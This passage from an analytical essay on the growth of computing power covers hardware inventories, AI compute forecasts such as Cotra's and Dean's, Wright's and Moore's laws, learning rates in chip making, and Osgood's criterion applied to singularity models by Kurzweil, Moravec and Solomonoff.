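| | 1986–1993 | 1993–2000 | 2000–2007 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose: number of devices | 8 | 7 | 10 | 8 |
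| General-purpose: performance per device | 36 | 70 | 42 | 49 |
| General-purpose: total capacity | 47 | 82 | 56 | 61 |
| Application-specific: number of devices | 16 | 15 | 11 | 14 |
| Application-specific: performance per device | 47 | 63 | 81 | 63 |
| Application-specific: total capacity | 70 | 87 | 101 | 86 |

Each total is the product of the two growth factors above it. For example, the total for general-purpose computers over the whole period is 1.08 × 1.49 = 1.61. One sentence in the paper mistakenly describes the 61% and 86% as growth in the number of computers rather than in capacity.

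Better devices account for about 80% of the growth in both groups, measured in logarithms. In DeLong and Summers's estimate, more than half came from having more computers. The two results are compatible because DeLong and Summers started with a world that had only 2,000 computers, while Hilbert's count starts in 1986, when millions of people already owned one. Hilbert also includes pocket calculators, which were common by then. Replacing a calculator with a phone leaves the number of devices unchanged, so the growth counts entirely as better performance.

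Combined capacity grew faster in each period, by 63%, 87% and 95% a year. Some of this acceleration would have happened even if neither group had sped up. The sum of two exponentials, unlike their product, grows at an increasing rate, which approaches the rate of the faster one as it makes up more of the total. General-purpose computers fell from 41% of capacity in 1986 to 3% in 2007. If each group had grown at its own average rate throughout, this shift alone would have raised combined growth from about 76% a year to 85%. The rest of the increase came mostly from graphics processors, whose rapid improvement raised the average for their group. General-purpose computing grew more slowly after 2000 than in the 1990s, so the inventory is poor evidence that computing as a whole was accelerating.

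Economic statistics from the 1990s show slower growth. DeLong cites estimates that the US stock of computer hardware grew about 17% a year in the first half of the decade and 36% in the second. These estimates cover only one country, and because they measure the stock in economic terms, they probably reflect the conservative official price indexes.

### Forecasts that multiply the factors

Forecasts of AI progress have used the same identity. *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020) estimated when someone could afford to train a transformative AI system, meaning one with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution. It calculated the available computation by multiplying the number of operations a dollar buys by the number of dollars a developer would spend on one training run.

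According to a summary by the AI researcher Rohin Shah, Cotra assumed that performance per dollar would double every two and a half years, growing by a factor of 1.32 a year. Spending on the largest training run would rise from a few million dollars in 2020 to $1 billion in 2025, then double about every two years, a factor of 1.41 a year. Together, these assumptions imply that the computation used in the largest run would grow by a factor of 1.87 a year after 2025, doubling about every 13 months. Cotra also assumed that performance per dollar could improve at most two-million-fold by 2100 and that the size of the largest economy would limit spending. Cotra accounted separately for better algorithms, which reduce the computation needed.

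*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) found that Cotra's forecast was close on spending and on performance per dollar. But the forecast assumed that training runs would stay about the same length, and they got longer. The computation in the largest runs grew about 3.6-fold a year, while the forecast implied about 2.8-fold. Actual growth may be even faster, as Epoch AI now puts it at fivefold a year since 2020 for frontier language models.

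The estimate for algorithms was much further off. Cotra expected gains of roughly 30% a year, based mainly on one study of image recognition, but the review puts the actual rate at 200%. With algorithms included, the forecast implied 3.6-fold growth a year and the measured figure was 10.7-fold, with most of the gap due to algorithms. An annual shortfall of this size compounds to a factor of more than 200 in five years, so a forecast can get both hardware factors nearly right and still be decades too late.

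*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) measures chip output by silicon area instead of money. It supports *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress. Dean assumed that performance per unit of chip area would grow 1.35-fold a year and the area of AI chips produced 1.65-fold, which multiply to about 2.25-fold after rounding.

The calculation avoids counting larger chips twice. Dean expected Nvidia's Rubin chip to be six times as fast as the H100, which is three years older, and about 2.4 times as large. Dividing by the increase in size leaves a 2.5-fold gain in speed per unit of area over three years, or about 1.35-fold a year. Multiplying the full sixfold gain by the growth in total chip area produced would have given threefold growth a year.

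Dean estimated output at 5 million H100-equivalents in 2024 and forecast 11 million in 2025, 25 million in 2026 and 60 million in 2027. The cumulative stock would grow from 8.5 million at the end of 2024 to 100 million at the end of 2027. Applying the identity to each quarter of Epoch AI's price-performance data, which use the same bit-adjusted unit, gives 5.0 million for 2024 and 15.7 million for 2025. Output therefore grew about threefold in 2025, compared with the 2.2-fold growth Dean expected. The forecast for that year was about 30% too low, although the two counts don't cover exactly the same chips.

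The cumulative total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI reported in January 2026 does not show that Dean's forecast of 18 million for the end of 2025 was too high. The January total measures 8-bit operations, counts each of the newest chips as fewer H100s and rests on incomplete data for the last quarter.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a later forecast that builds on Dean's, puts growth in computing power at about 2.2-fold a year today, down from 3.4-fold historically, and expects it to fall to 1.25-fold by 2031 as chip-making equipment runs short. If the decline is steady, computing power would grow about ninefold in five years, compared with more than fiftyfold at a constant 2.2-fold a year. Dean also expected growth in the area of AI chips to slow to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027, once AI chips used up the spare capacity of advanced factories. With performance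 per area still growing 1.35-fold, total output would then grow about 1.7-fold a year.

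## How growing output lowers cost

Forecasts like Cotra's and Dean's treat chip improvement and output growth separately, but the two may be linked, because manufacturers tend to get better at making a product as they make more of it. Wright's law holds that a product's unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output, the total number ever made, doubles. Theodore Wright proposed it in 1936 for a single model of airplane built in a single plant.

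### How Wright's law turns into Moore's law

If *Y* is cumulative output and *C* is the cost of the first unit, Wright's law is

cost = *C* × *Y*^(−*w*)

Each doubling of *Y* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*w*). The percentage by which cost falls, 1 − 2^(−*w*), is the learning rate. A learning rate of 20% corresponds to a *w* of about 0.32. At that rate, if the first unit costs $100, the second costs $80, the fourth $64 and the 1,024th about $11. Halving the cost again takes thousands more units, so costs fall more and more slowly at a factory with constant output.

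With exponentially growing output, costs can keep falling at a constant rate. Devendra Sahal, who studied technological change, showed this in 1979. Suppose cumulative output grows at the continuous rate *g*, so that *Y* = *Y*₀e^(*gt*). Substituting this into Wright's law gives

cost = *CY*₀^(−*w*) × e^(−*wgt*)

The first part is a constant, and the second falls exponentially at the rate *wg*. This is Moore's law in the broad sense, with cost falling faster when output grows faster. With 20% learning, for example, cost falls 14% a year if cumulative output grows 60% a year, but 7% a year if it grows 25%.

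The two factors in the product are then no longer independent. If quantity grows at the rate *g* and price falls in step with cost, at the rate *wg*, spending grows at (1 − *w*)*g*. A forecast in which output growth slows, as Dean's does after 2027, should therefore also have cost falling more slowly, at least to the extent that output drives cost down.

### Testing the two laws against each other

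Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared the two laws on 62 technologies, including transistors, memory chips, solar panels, aluminum and beer. Each record covered 10 to 39 years of annual costs (or prices) and production. For many past dates, they fit each law to the data up to that date and predicted the costs that followed. They measured each error as the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and actual costs.

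Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was only slightly worse. For all the laws tested, the square root of the error rose by roughly 0.025 for each additional year ahead. Differences between technologies were about ten times larger than differences between laws, so accuracy depended much more on the technology being forecast than on the law used.

One of the other formulas in the test related cost to the current year's production, as economies of scale would. It made worse short-range forecasts, which suggests that past production matters in its own right. Another, which Nordhaus proposed, combined Wright's law with a time trend. It fit past data well but forecast so erratically that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. The data couldn't show how much of the fall in cost came from experience and how much would have happened anyway.

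Sahal's result explains the near tie. Cumulative output had grown roughly exponentially for almost every technology, and in that case the two laws make the same prediction. Nagy and colleagues also estimated *w* directly for each technology and found that it closely matched the rate of cost decline divided by the growth rate of cumulative output.

Cumulative output is a running total, so it smooths out the fluctuations in production that might otherwise separate Wright's law from Moore's law. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues calculated in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) that if output grows about 10% a year, the fluctuations in the growth of cumulative output are less than a quarter as large as those in output itself. When they tested both laws on 51 technologies, Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's law, even though they gave it the actual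 future production, which a real forecaster wouldn't have.

Moore's law is therefore a usable forecasting method even if output drives costs. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how reliable it is. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, in which each year's change is a constant trend plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. If a forecaster estimates the trend from *m* yearly changes, the expected squared error after τ years is proportional to τ + τ²/*m*. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from error in the estimated trend.

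Farmer and Lafond checked this on 53 technologies, using 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on only five yearly changes. The errors grew about as predicted once Farmer and Lafond allowed for shocks that partly persist into the next year. For transistors, they had 38 years of prices, which fell at a continuous rate of 50% a year. Extending that trend by ten years gives a fall of about 150-fold, and their formula implies a typical error of a factor of two to three in either direction. This is impressive for a method that uses no information about factories or research, but a government or chip maker can't use it to predict what would happen if output grew faster than usual.

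### How fast chip makers learn

Chipmakers can improve a lot with experience. As much as 90% of a new chip's early output can be defective, but that share can fall below 10% as the maker gains experience, according to *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994). The paper cites an estimate that yield problems made up about 80% of the cost of a 64-kilobit memory chip in 1982.

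Irwin and Klenow studied seven generations of DRAM, from 4-kilobit to 16-megabit chips, using quarterly prices and shipments for 32 firms between 1974 and 1992. They had no data on production costs, so they inferred them from prices and market shares, using a standard model of competition in which each firm decides how much to produce. The estimated learning rates ranged from 10% to 27% and averaged 20%.

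People in the industry had usually quoted 28%. Irwin and Klenow traced that figure through a 1983 government report to a magazine article and a Commerce Department study, which had simply compared average chip prices with cumulative output between 1964 and 1975. The same kind of comparison on their own data gave 16% to 24%.

A firm learned about three times as much from making one more chip as from a rival making one, whether or not the rival was in the same country. Little of this experience carried over to the next generation of chips. Irwin and Klenow found a marginally significant effect in only two of the seven generations. A 20% learning rate therefore describes how a given memory chip gets cheaper during its few years on the market, not the gain from replacing it with one that holds four times as much.

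Estimates that span several decades include those replacements and are much higher. Lafond and colleagues report a *w* of 0.68 for DRAM and 0.85 for transistors, equivalent to learning rates of 38% and 44%. Moore's figures for 1968 to 2002 imply a *w* of about 0.79, since shipments rose 300 million-fold while the price of a transistor fell five million-fold.

Better technology raises the number of transistors directly, so we can't attribute these higher values to experience. Suppose factories process the same area of silicon at the same cost every year, while engineers double transistor density every two years. The number of transistors made then doubles every two years, and the cost of each halves. These data would fit Wright's law perfectly, with a learning rate of 50%, even if nobody had learned anything from making more chips.

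Measuring output by area avoids this problem, but learning then explains only a small fall in cost. The area of silicon processed has grown about 3.5% a year since 2000. If cumulative area grew at the same pace, a 20% learning rate would lower costs by only about 1% a year. The recent boom in AI chips also adds less factory experience than its growth rate suggests, because much of the added output came from production lines that would otherwise have made other chips.

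Experience may also be a stand-in for engineers' effort. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* found that the learning curve in chip making results from deliberate work to raise yields, rather than being a by-product of volume. Engineers presumably do more of this work when higher yields would save more chips. But if this work is what lowers costs, a factory that doubled its output without it would see its costs fall less than Wright's law predicts.

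### Does output lower cost, or does low cost raise output?

Falling prices lead people to buy more, so cost would fall as cumulative output rose even if experience had no effect. Nordhaus made this criticism of learning curves in 2014. Suppose cost falls at a continuous rate of 20% a year for reasons unrelated to output, and each 1% fall in price raises sales by 1.5%. Suppose demand also grows 10% a year because of rising incomes. Output then grows at 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.1, or 40% a year. Plotting cost against cumulative output gives a *w* of 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, which implies a learning rate of 29% even though experience did nothing to lower cost.

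Adding a time trend to the analysis should separate the two effects, but time and the logarithm of cumulative output usually rise together so steadily that the estimates become unstable. One earlier study that Irwin and Klenow cite found no significant learning for DRAM after controlling for time and current output, although their own simple estimates held up under a similar check.

Testing whether growing output lowers cost requires a case in which output changed abruptly for reasons unrelated to cost. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) used American military production in the Second World War in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* The armed forces ordered what the fighting required, and a review board reminded procurement officials in 1943 that the criterion was "not low costs but victory." Orders also rose and fell sharply, so output did not follow a smooth exponential. Ford's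 M-20 armored car went into production in May 1943 and reached 400 a month by September. Output had fallen steeply by the following spring, but labor hours per car kept falling.

The study combines three sets of data. The first has monthly labor hours per unit for 152 series, mostly for aircraft but also for some ships and vehicles, and includes records from Ford's archives. The second has an early and a late unit cost for each of 523 military products, partly from a formerly classified handbook. The third has price indexes for broad categories of War Department contracts. For each set, the study estimated how much the change in cost depended on the change in cumulative output and how much on a constant monthly trend, which represents all progress unrelated to experience with the product.

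The table converts the estimates into learning rates.

| Data | Learning rate without a time trend | Learning rate with a time trend | Share of the cost decline due to the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor hours | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 12% | 7% | 54% |

Experience and outside progress contributed about equally overall. In all three datasets, leaving out the time trend made learning look faster than it was.

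The labor data give the clearest evidence that making more of something lowers its cost, though they leave out other costs, and factories were also adding machinery at the time. The contract prices are weaker evidence because the effect of experience was no longer statistically significant with the time trend included, and it disappeared when each category could have its own trend.

Wartime factories mostly made large numbers of a fixed design, which suits learning by repetition, while chip makers change designs every few years. Learning may therefore account for even less of the long-run fall in the cost of computing than it did for munitions. But some of what the study counts as outside progress may be learning that spread from other industries, which would also have depended on those industries' output.

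### The loop between price and demand

If more output lowers prices and lower prices raise output, rising output and falling prices can sustain each other. The strength of this feedback depends on the price elasticity of demand, η, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent.

Suppose price falls in step with cost, so that it is proportional to *Y*^(−*w*), and the quantity bought each year is proportional to price^(−η). The quantity bought is then proportional to *Y*^(*w*η). Since it is also the amount by which cumulative output grows each year,

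d*Y*/d*t* = *kY*^(*w*η)

where *k* is a constant that depends on the size of the market. The outcome depends on whether *w*η is below, equal to or above 1. The reason is easiest to see from doubling times. To double again, an industry has to make twice as many units as it did for the last doubling. The lower price, meanwhile, has multiplied annual sales by 2^(*w*η). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1 − *w*η) times as long as the one before.

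The table gives an example of each case, with *Y* starting at 1.

| *w*η | Cumulative output after *t* years | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + *kt*/2)² | 1.41 times as long |
| 1 | e^(*kt*) | The same |
| 2 | 1/(1 − *kt*) | Half as long |

When *w*η is below 1, output eventually grows as a power of time, *t*^(1/(1 − *w*η)), and its percentage growth rate falls toward zero. When *w*η is exactly 1, growth is exponential. When it is above 1, the doubling time shrinks so quickly that output doubles infinitely many times in a finite time. In the last row, output becomes infinite at *t* = 1/*k*.

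A singularity therefore requires η to exceed 1/*w*. With the 20% learning rate that Irwin and Klenow found, this threshold is about 3.1. The next table lists the threshold for other estimates of the learning rate.

| Estimate | Learning rate | *w* | η must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime unit costs, with time trend | 4% | 0.06 | 18 |
| Wartime labor hours, with time trend | 14% | 0.22 | 4.6 |
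| Memory chips, average | 20% | 0.32 | 3.1 |
| Memory chips, fastest generation | 27% | 0.46 | 2.2 |
| DRAM, over 37 years | 38% | 0.68 | 1.5 |
| Transistors, over 38 years | 44% | 0.85 | 1.2 |

### How strongly demand responds to price

Irwin and Klenow collected published elasticities for chips, which range from 1.5 to 2.3. One study found 1.6 for integrated circuits in the early 1970s, and another found 1.5 for one-megabit memory chips in the late 1980s. With 20% learning, *w*η would be between 0.48 and 0.74, well short of the threshold. At an elasticity of 1.8, each doubling of cumulative output would take about a third longer than the last. If the first doubling took one year, the tenth would take almost 14 years.

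Combining the highest learning rate of any generation with the highest elasticity gives a *w*η of 1.05, just above the threshold of 1. But each memory chip is sold for only a few years, and most of the experience is lost when the next one replaces it, so such a loop would not last long.

The industry's history rules out transistors being over the threshold, although the long-run estimates are harder to dismiss because even an elasticity of 1.5 would put them there. With a *w* of 0.85 and an elasticity of 1.5, each doubling would take 17% less time than the last. Transistor shipments doubled about every 1.2 years on average between 1968 and 2002. If the industry had started at that pace and sped up as the equation requires, its output would have become infinite in about seven years. Instead, growth in shipments slowed after 2002.

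At least one of the two numbers must therefore be too high, and probably both are. The long-run *w* includes all the progress that would have happened anyway, as well as the progress that came from experience. An elasticity of 1.5 looks too high for transistors as a whole. Moore's figures for prices and shipments would imply an elasticity of 1.27 if falling prices were the only reason people bought more. Rising incomes and new uses must also have increased sales, so the true figure is probably lower. The published estimates may be higher because they cover particular kinds of chip, and when one kind gets cheaper, some buyers switch to it from another.

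Long-run trends can't show how close the industry is to the threshold. Attributing the whole fall in price to output gives an estimate of *w* equal to the rate of price decline divided by the growth rate of output. If all the growth in output is instead attributed to the fall in price, the estimate of η is the reciprocal of that ratio. The product of the two estimates is therefore exactly 1 for any industry with steady trends, whatever the true causes are.

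### When demand also grows for other reasons

Below the threshold, the loop can't sustain exponential growth by itself, but it can amplify growth that comes from elsewhere. Suppose demand would grow at the rate *h* even at constant prices, because of rising incomes or new uses for computers. If cumulative output grows at a steady rate *g*, prices fall at *wg*, which adds *w*η*g* to the growth in sales. In a steady state sales must also grow at *g*, so *g* = *w*η*g* + *h*, or

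*g* = *h*/(1 − *w*η)

With 20% learning and an elasticity of 1.1, the multiplier 1/(1 − *w*η) is about 1.55. If outside demand grows 5% a year, output grows 7.7% a year and cost falls 2.5% a year. The multiplier rises steeply as *w*η approaches the threshold of 1, reaching 10 when *w*η is 0.9. Above the threshold, growth keeps speeding up and never settles at a steady rate.

Computation has become cheaper much faster than 2.5% a year, so most of the fall must have another source. If cost also falls at a rate *a* for reasons unrelated to output, the formula becomes

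*g* = (*h* + *a*η)/(1 − *w*η)

In Lafond and colleagues' data, the total number of transistors ever made grew at a continuous rate of 58% a year, while their price fell at 50% a year. With the same learning rate and elasticity as before, the formula matches both trends if outside progress lowered costs by 31% a year and outside demand grew by 3% a year. With those values but no learning, output would have grown 38% a year and cost would have fallen 31% a year. Other combinations would fit the data equally well, and this one assumes that learning measured within generations of memory chips applies to the whole industry. If this combination is roughly right, the loop made growth about 1.5 times as fast as it would have been without learning, but did not make it accelerate.

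Even an industry above the threshold would need buyers with unlimited money. At an elasticity of 4, each halving of price raises total spending eightfold. Once buyers reach a fixed budget, a 1% fall in price lets them buy only about 1% more, so the effective elasticity drops to 1 and the equation becomes d*Y*/d*t* = *kY*^*w*, where *w* is below 1 for any learning rate under 50%. At a 20% learning rate, cumulative output grows roughly as *t*^1.5 under a fixed budget. If the budget grows at a constant rate, output grows about 1.5 times as fast as the budget.

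## When feedback gives exponential growth and when it gives a singularity

The loop between price and demand leads to a singularity only when *w*η is greater than 1. Computing may also speed up its own growth through research, since better computers help people (or AI systems) work out how to build the next ones. Published equations for this second loop give anything from ordinary exponential growth to growth that reaches infinity within five years. They differ mainly in how strongly each gain speeds up the next, and a mathematical test from 1898 shows how strong that effect must be to produce a singularity.

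### Osgood's criterion

Let *W* be the quantity that grows, such as knowledge of how to build computers, and suppose its growth depends only on its present size:

d*W*/d*t* = *f*(*W*)

Here *f*(*W*) is always positive. A small increase d*W* takes a time of d*W*/*f*(*W*), so the time needed to climb from a starting value *W*₀ all the way to infinity is the sum of these small times:

*T* = ∫ d*W*/*f*(*W*), taken from *W*₀ to infinity

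If the integral is finite, *W* becomes infinite at time *T*. Otherwise *W* may grow without limit, but it is finite at every date. *An Osgood's criterion for a semilinear stochastic differential equation* (2014) credits this result to W. F. Osgood.

As in the demand loop, a singularity requires the doublings to get shorter quickly enough for their total length to be finite. The integral gives these results for four choices of *f*:

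- For *W*, the elapsed time rises as ln *W*, which has no upper limit. Growth is exponential.
- For *W* ln *W*, the elapsed time rises as ln(ln *W*). This also has no upper limit, although it rises extremely slowly. Growth is double-exponential.
- For *W*(ln *W*)², the total time is 1/ln *W*₀, so there is a singularity.
- For *W*^(1+ε), the total time is 1/(ε*W*₀^ε), so there is a singularity for any ε above zero, however small.

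The table gives the time each equation takes to reach various sizes. All start at *W* = 2.718, where ln *W* is 1.

| *f*(*W*) | 1,000 | 1 million | 10^12 | 10^100 | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *W* | 5.9 | 12.8 | 26.6 | 229 | never |
| *W* ln *W* | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 5.4 | never |
| *W*(ln *W*)² | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.996 | 1 |
| *W*^1.1 | 4.0 | 6.5 | 8.4 | 9.05 | 9.05 |

The second row never reaches infinity, yet it reaches 10^100 before the last row reaches a million. The last row doesn't overtake it until *W* has about 3,700 digits. No real quantity of computing could come near that, so whether an equation has a singularity can be a poor guide to how fast it grows over the range that matters.

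Measurement alone also cannot settle the question. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the integral depends on *f* all the way to infinity, while any data cover a limited range. Economists usually get around this by assuming that *f* is a power of *W*. Any growth faster than exponential then leads to a singularity, so *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that the same condition produces both lasting acceleration and infinity at a finite date. Ord objects that the two coincide only because *f* is assumed to be a power. If *f* could be *W* ln *W*, growth could accelerate forever without a singularity.

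### Kurzweil's equations

Kurzweil wanted to explain the double-exponential curve he had fitted to the history of computing. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, he let *V* be the computing speed that a unit of money buys and *W* be knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that speed is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to speed:

*V* = *c*₁*W*

d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*V*

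Substituting one into the other gives d*W*/d*t* = *c*₁*c*₂*W*, so knowledge and speed both grow exponentially at a steady rate, even with a full feedback loop in which better computers produce the knowledge for still better ones.

To get acceleration, Kurzweil added the resources that society spends on computing, *N*, and assumed that they grow exponentially, as *c*₃e^(*c*₄*t*). Knowledge now grows in proportion to *N* times *V*:

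d*W*/d*t* = *c*₁*c*₂*c*₃e^(*c*₄*t*) × *W*

The percentage growth rate of *W* now rises exponentially at the rate *c*₄, so *W* is double-exponential.

The equation predicts a much larger effect than the record shows. In Kurzweil's fitted curve, the growth rate rises by only 1.2% a year, so *N* would have to grow at that pace. Chip revenue, a rough stand-in for *N*, grew 14% a year from 1968 to 2002, or about 8% after inflation. If *N* grew that fast, the equation implies that the growth rate of price-performance rose more than tenfold between 1970 and 2000. In Nordhaus's figures, it rose by a factor of about 1.7. Either much of the money did nothing to speed up progress, or progress became harder to make.

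Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, questioned why the model has *N* grow on a fixed timetable, when better computers presumably enlarge the economy that pays for computing. Sandberg concluded that any positive feedback from *W* to *N* would produce a singularity. That holds if *N* grows as any positive power of *W*, because *f* is then *W*^(1+ε) and the integral is finite. But if *N* grows only as ln *W*, the result is still double-exponential.

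Without such feedback, even very fast growth in *N* can't produce a singularity. Osgood's criterion extends easily to cases where *f* also contains a factor that changes with time, as *On the Distribution of Explosion Time of Stochastic Differential Equations* (2013) shows for a wider class of equations. The integral of d*W*/*W* out to infinity is infinite, so *W* could become infinite by some date only if the resources accumulated by then were infinite too.

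Kurzweil worked out that stronger feedback, such as d*W*/d*t* = *W*² or any other power of *W* above 1, leads to a singularity, where *W* becomes infinite. He rejected these equations because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy, and because the historical data seemed to him to match a double exponential.

Kurzweil proposed *W* + *W* ln *W* for the growth of knowledge, based on an analogy with networks. If the internet doubles in size, its value to each user rises but does not double. He took that value to be proportional to the logarithm of the number of users, *n*, which makes the value of the whole network proportional to *n* ln *n*. Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, had estimated the network's value as proportional to *n*², which would give a singularity where Kurzweil's estimate does not.

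Neither of Kurzweil's reasons supports his equation very well. Finite resources are a reason to expect growth to level off, whatever the equation. A double exponential outgrows any finite supply of matter and energy too, and in the table above it does so sooner than one of the singular curves. His equation has also matched the data poorly since 2006.

### Power per computer times the number of computers

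In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) tried several equations, beginning with the idea that inventions multiply one another's effects. If a new circuit doubles a computer's speed and a new algorithm halves the work, together they give a fourfold gain. Speed *V* is then exponential in knowledge *W*, or *V* = e^*W*.

If a constant number of people add to knowledge at a steady pace, *W* = *t* and *V* = e^*t*, which is ordinary exponential progress. If computers do the research instead, d*W*/d*t* = e^*W*, and there is a singularity. Moravec considered a mixture of the two most realistic, with people working steadily and computers adding more and more:

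d*W*/d*t* = 1 + *V*

The solution is *V* = 1/(e^(−*t*) − 1), which becomes infinite at *t* = 0. The doubling time here is how long speed would take to double with human researchers alone. Computers contribute about a thousandth as much to research as people do ten doubling times before the singularity, a third as much two doubling times before it, and an equal amount one doubling time before it. If speed had been doubling every two years, growth would look like the ordinary trend for decades and then reach infinity two years after computers began contributing as much as people.

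Moravec thought *V* = e^*W* was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete, and searching a larger body of knowledge takes more computation. He tried weaker assumptions and still got a singularity with *V* = e^√*W*. Growth became exponential only with *V* = *W*.

He then supposed that the power of each computer is proportional to knowledge, and that the number of computers is too. The world's total computing power is the product of the two, so *V* = *W*². With people still contributing steadily,

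d*W*/d*t* = *W*² + 1

and the solution is *W* = tan *t*. Starting from zero, knowledge reaches 1 at *t* = 0.79, 14 at *t* = 1.5 and infinity at π/2, or about 1.57.

In this case, multiplying better computers by more computers does produce a singularity. If only the number of computers or only the power per computer grew with knowledge, and the other were constant, total power would be proportional to *W* and growth would be exponential. When both grow with knowledge, and knowledge grows with their product, the exponent of *W* in the growth rate rises from 1 to 2. The result differs from the earlier calculation, where two exponentials only made a steeper exponential, because both factors now depend on the growth they cause.

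The assumption about the number of computers is much weaker than the other. Knowledge can make each computer better at a given price, but buying more computers takes more money. With a fixed budget and a fixed price per machine, the number of computers stays the same and total power is only proportional to *W*. Moravec's result therefore requires spending to rise indefinitely in proportion to knowledge.

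Osgood's criterion shows what happens between *V* = *W* and *V* = *W*², a region that Moravec called analytically hard and could not work out. Every exponent above 1 produces a singularity, so nearly the whole region is singular. The non-singular part next to *V* = *W* contains ordinary functions such as *W* ln *W*, whereas Moravec guessed that growth just short of a singularity would be too fast for any computer to calculate.

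He later found this out himself by solving individual cases. For d*W*/d*t* = *W*^(1+1/*n*), starting at 1, Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, obtained

*W* = (*n*/(*n* − *t*))^*n*

which becomes infinite at *t* = *n*. As *n* increases, the exponent approaches 1, the singularity moves further into the future and the formula turns into e^*t*. In years, if *W* starts out growing at a rate that would double it every two years, the singularity comes after:

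- 2.9 years with an exponent of 2
- 5.8 years with an exponent of 1.5
- 29 years with an exponent of 1.1
- 289 years with an exponent of 1.01

Moravec also checked growth rates with logarithmic factors. A rate of *W*(1 + ln *W*) gives a double exponential, while squaring the bracket again gives a singularity. Multiplying the unsquared rate by the logarithm of a logarithm gives a triple exponential, and each further nested logarithm adds another exponential.

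### Solomonoff's model

*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) quotes a version of the best-known argument for a singularity in computing, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of research, and AI systems running on those computers take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take four years in total.

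Hutter traces the argument to Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of machine learning, who had published a more detailed model. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, had more researchers instead of faster ones, and included what they cost. In his model, *c* is the size of the computer science community, counting people and the AI systems equivalent to them, and *x* is the computing power a dollar buys. Both are 1 at the start, when AI has reached the level of a human scientist. The community grows as money buys computers:

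d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*

*R* is the rate of spending. *R* = 1 means that a year's spending at the starting price would buy as much research capacity as the whole human community has. The growth rate of price-performance is proportional to the size of the community:

d ln *x*/d*t* = *Ac*

Solomonoff assumed that a constant community doubles price-performance every four years, so *A* = (ln 2)/4, or 0.173. To solve the model, rewrite the second equation as d*x*/d*t* = *Acx* and divide it by the first. This gives *R* d*x* = *Ac* d*c*, and integrating from the starting point gives *R*(*x* − 1) = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2. Putting that back into the first equation leaves only *c*:

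d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*

The right-hand side grows as *c*² for large *c*, so the integral in Osgood's criterion is finite for any positive *R*. Solomonoff's printed dates are all about 0.1 years later than the dates from direct integration, a difference too small to affect his argument.

| *R* | Singularity, as printed (years) | Singularity, by direct integration (years) | Size of the community at that date without feedback |
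|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 | 4.5 | 7.9 |
| 0.1 | 11.11 | 11.0 | 4.3 |
| 0.01 | 21.51 | 21.4 | 3.3 |

The last column shows the result if the larger community does not speed up progress. Replacing *c* with 1 in the second equation makes *x* double every four years forever, and *c* = 1 + *R*(e^(*At*) − 1)/*A*. This growth is exponential, and by the time the full model reaches infinity, the community without feedback has grown only three- to eightfold.

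Spending affects the date surprisingly little. Cutting it by 99%, from *R* = 1 to *R* = 0.01, delays the singularity from 4.5 years to 21.4. Even a small purchase of computers contributes to research, the research lets the same money buy more computing power next time, and this feedback eventually produces most of the growth.

Solomonoff's main example used *R* = 0.1, based on his guesses that hardware equal to 10,000 human scientists would cost $100 million by 2025 and that someone would spend $10 million a year on it. He thought it very likely that the community would grow at least 100-fold in the 11 years before the predicted infinity, though he didn't believe in the infinity itself.

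The equation does give that much growth, but nearly all of it comes at the end. The community doubles after 5.3 years, reaches 10 times its original size after 9.8 years and 100 times after 10.9. As it grows from 10 times to 100 times, which takes about a year, computing power per dollar rises 100-fold. At the recent rate of 49% a year, the same gain would take more than eleven years. A prediction of hundredfold growth therefore depends more than a tenfold one would on the period when the equation is least believable.

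### Adding diminishing returns

Solomonoff assumed that doubling the number of researchers always doubles the rate of progress, and that progress never gets harder. He acknowledged that continued cheapening had depended on entirely new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and that faith in the next ones rested on past performance. Two extra parameters relax these assumptions:

d ln *x*/d*t* = *Ac*^λ*x*^(−β)

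If λ is below 1, twice as many researchers make less than twice as much progress, for instance because they duplicate one another's work. If β is above zero, each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last. The original model has λ = 1 and β = 0. Economists use the same parameters for research in general, and *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses them for AI software.

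Suppose spending stays constant. Dividing this equation by d*c*/d*t* = *Rx* and integrating, as before, shows that for large *c*, *x* becomes proportional to *c*^((1+λ)/(1+β)). The size of the community then follows

d*c*/d*t* = *kc*^((1+λ)/(1+β))

where *k* is a constant. The exponent is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, so that is the condition for a singularity. As with the demand loop, growth is exponential at the threshold and slows to a power of time below it.

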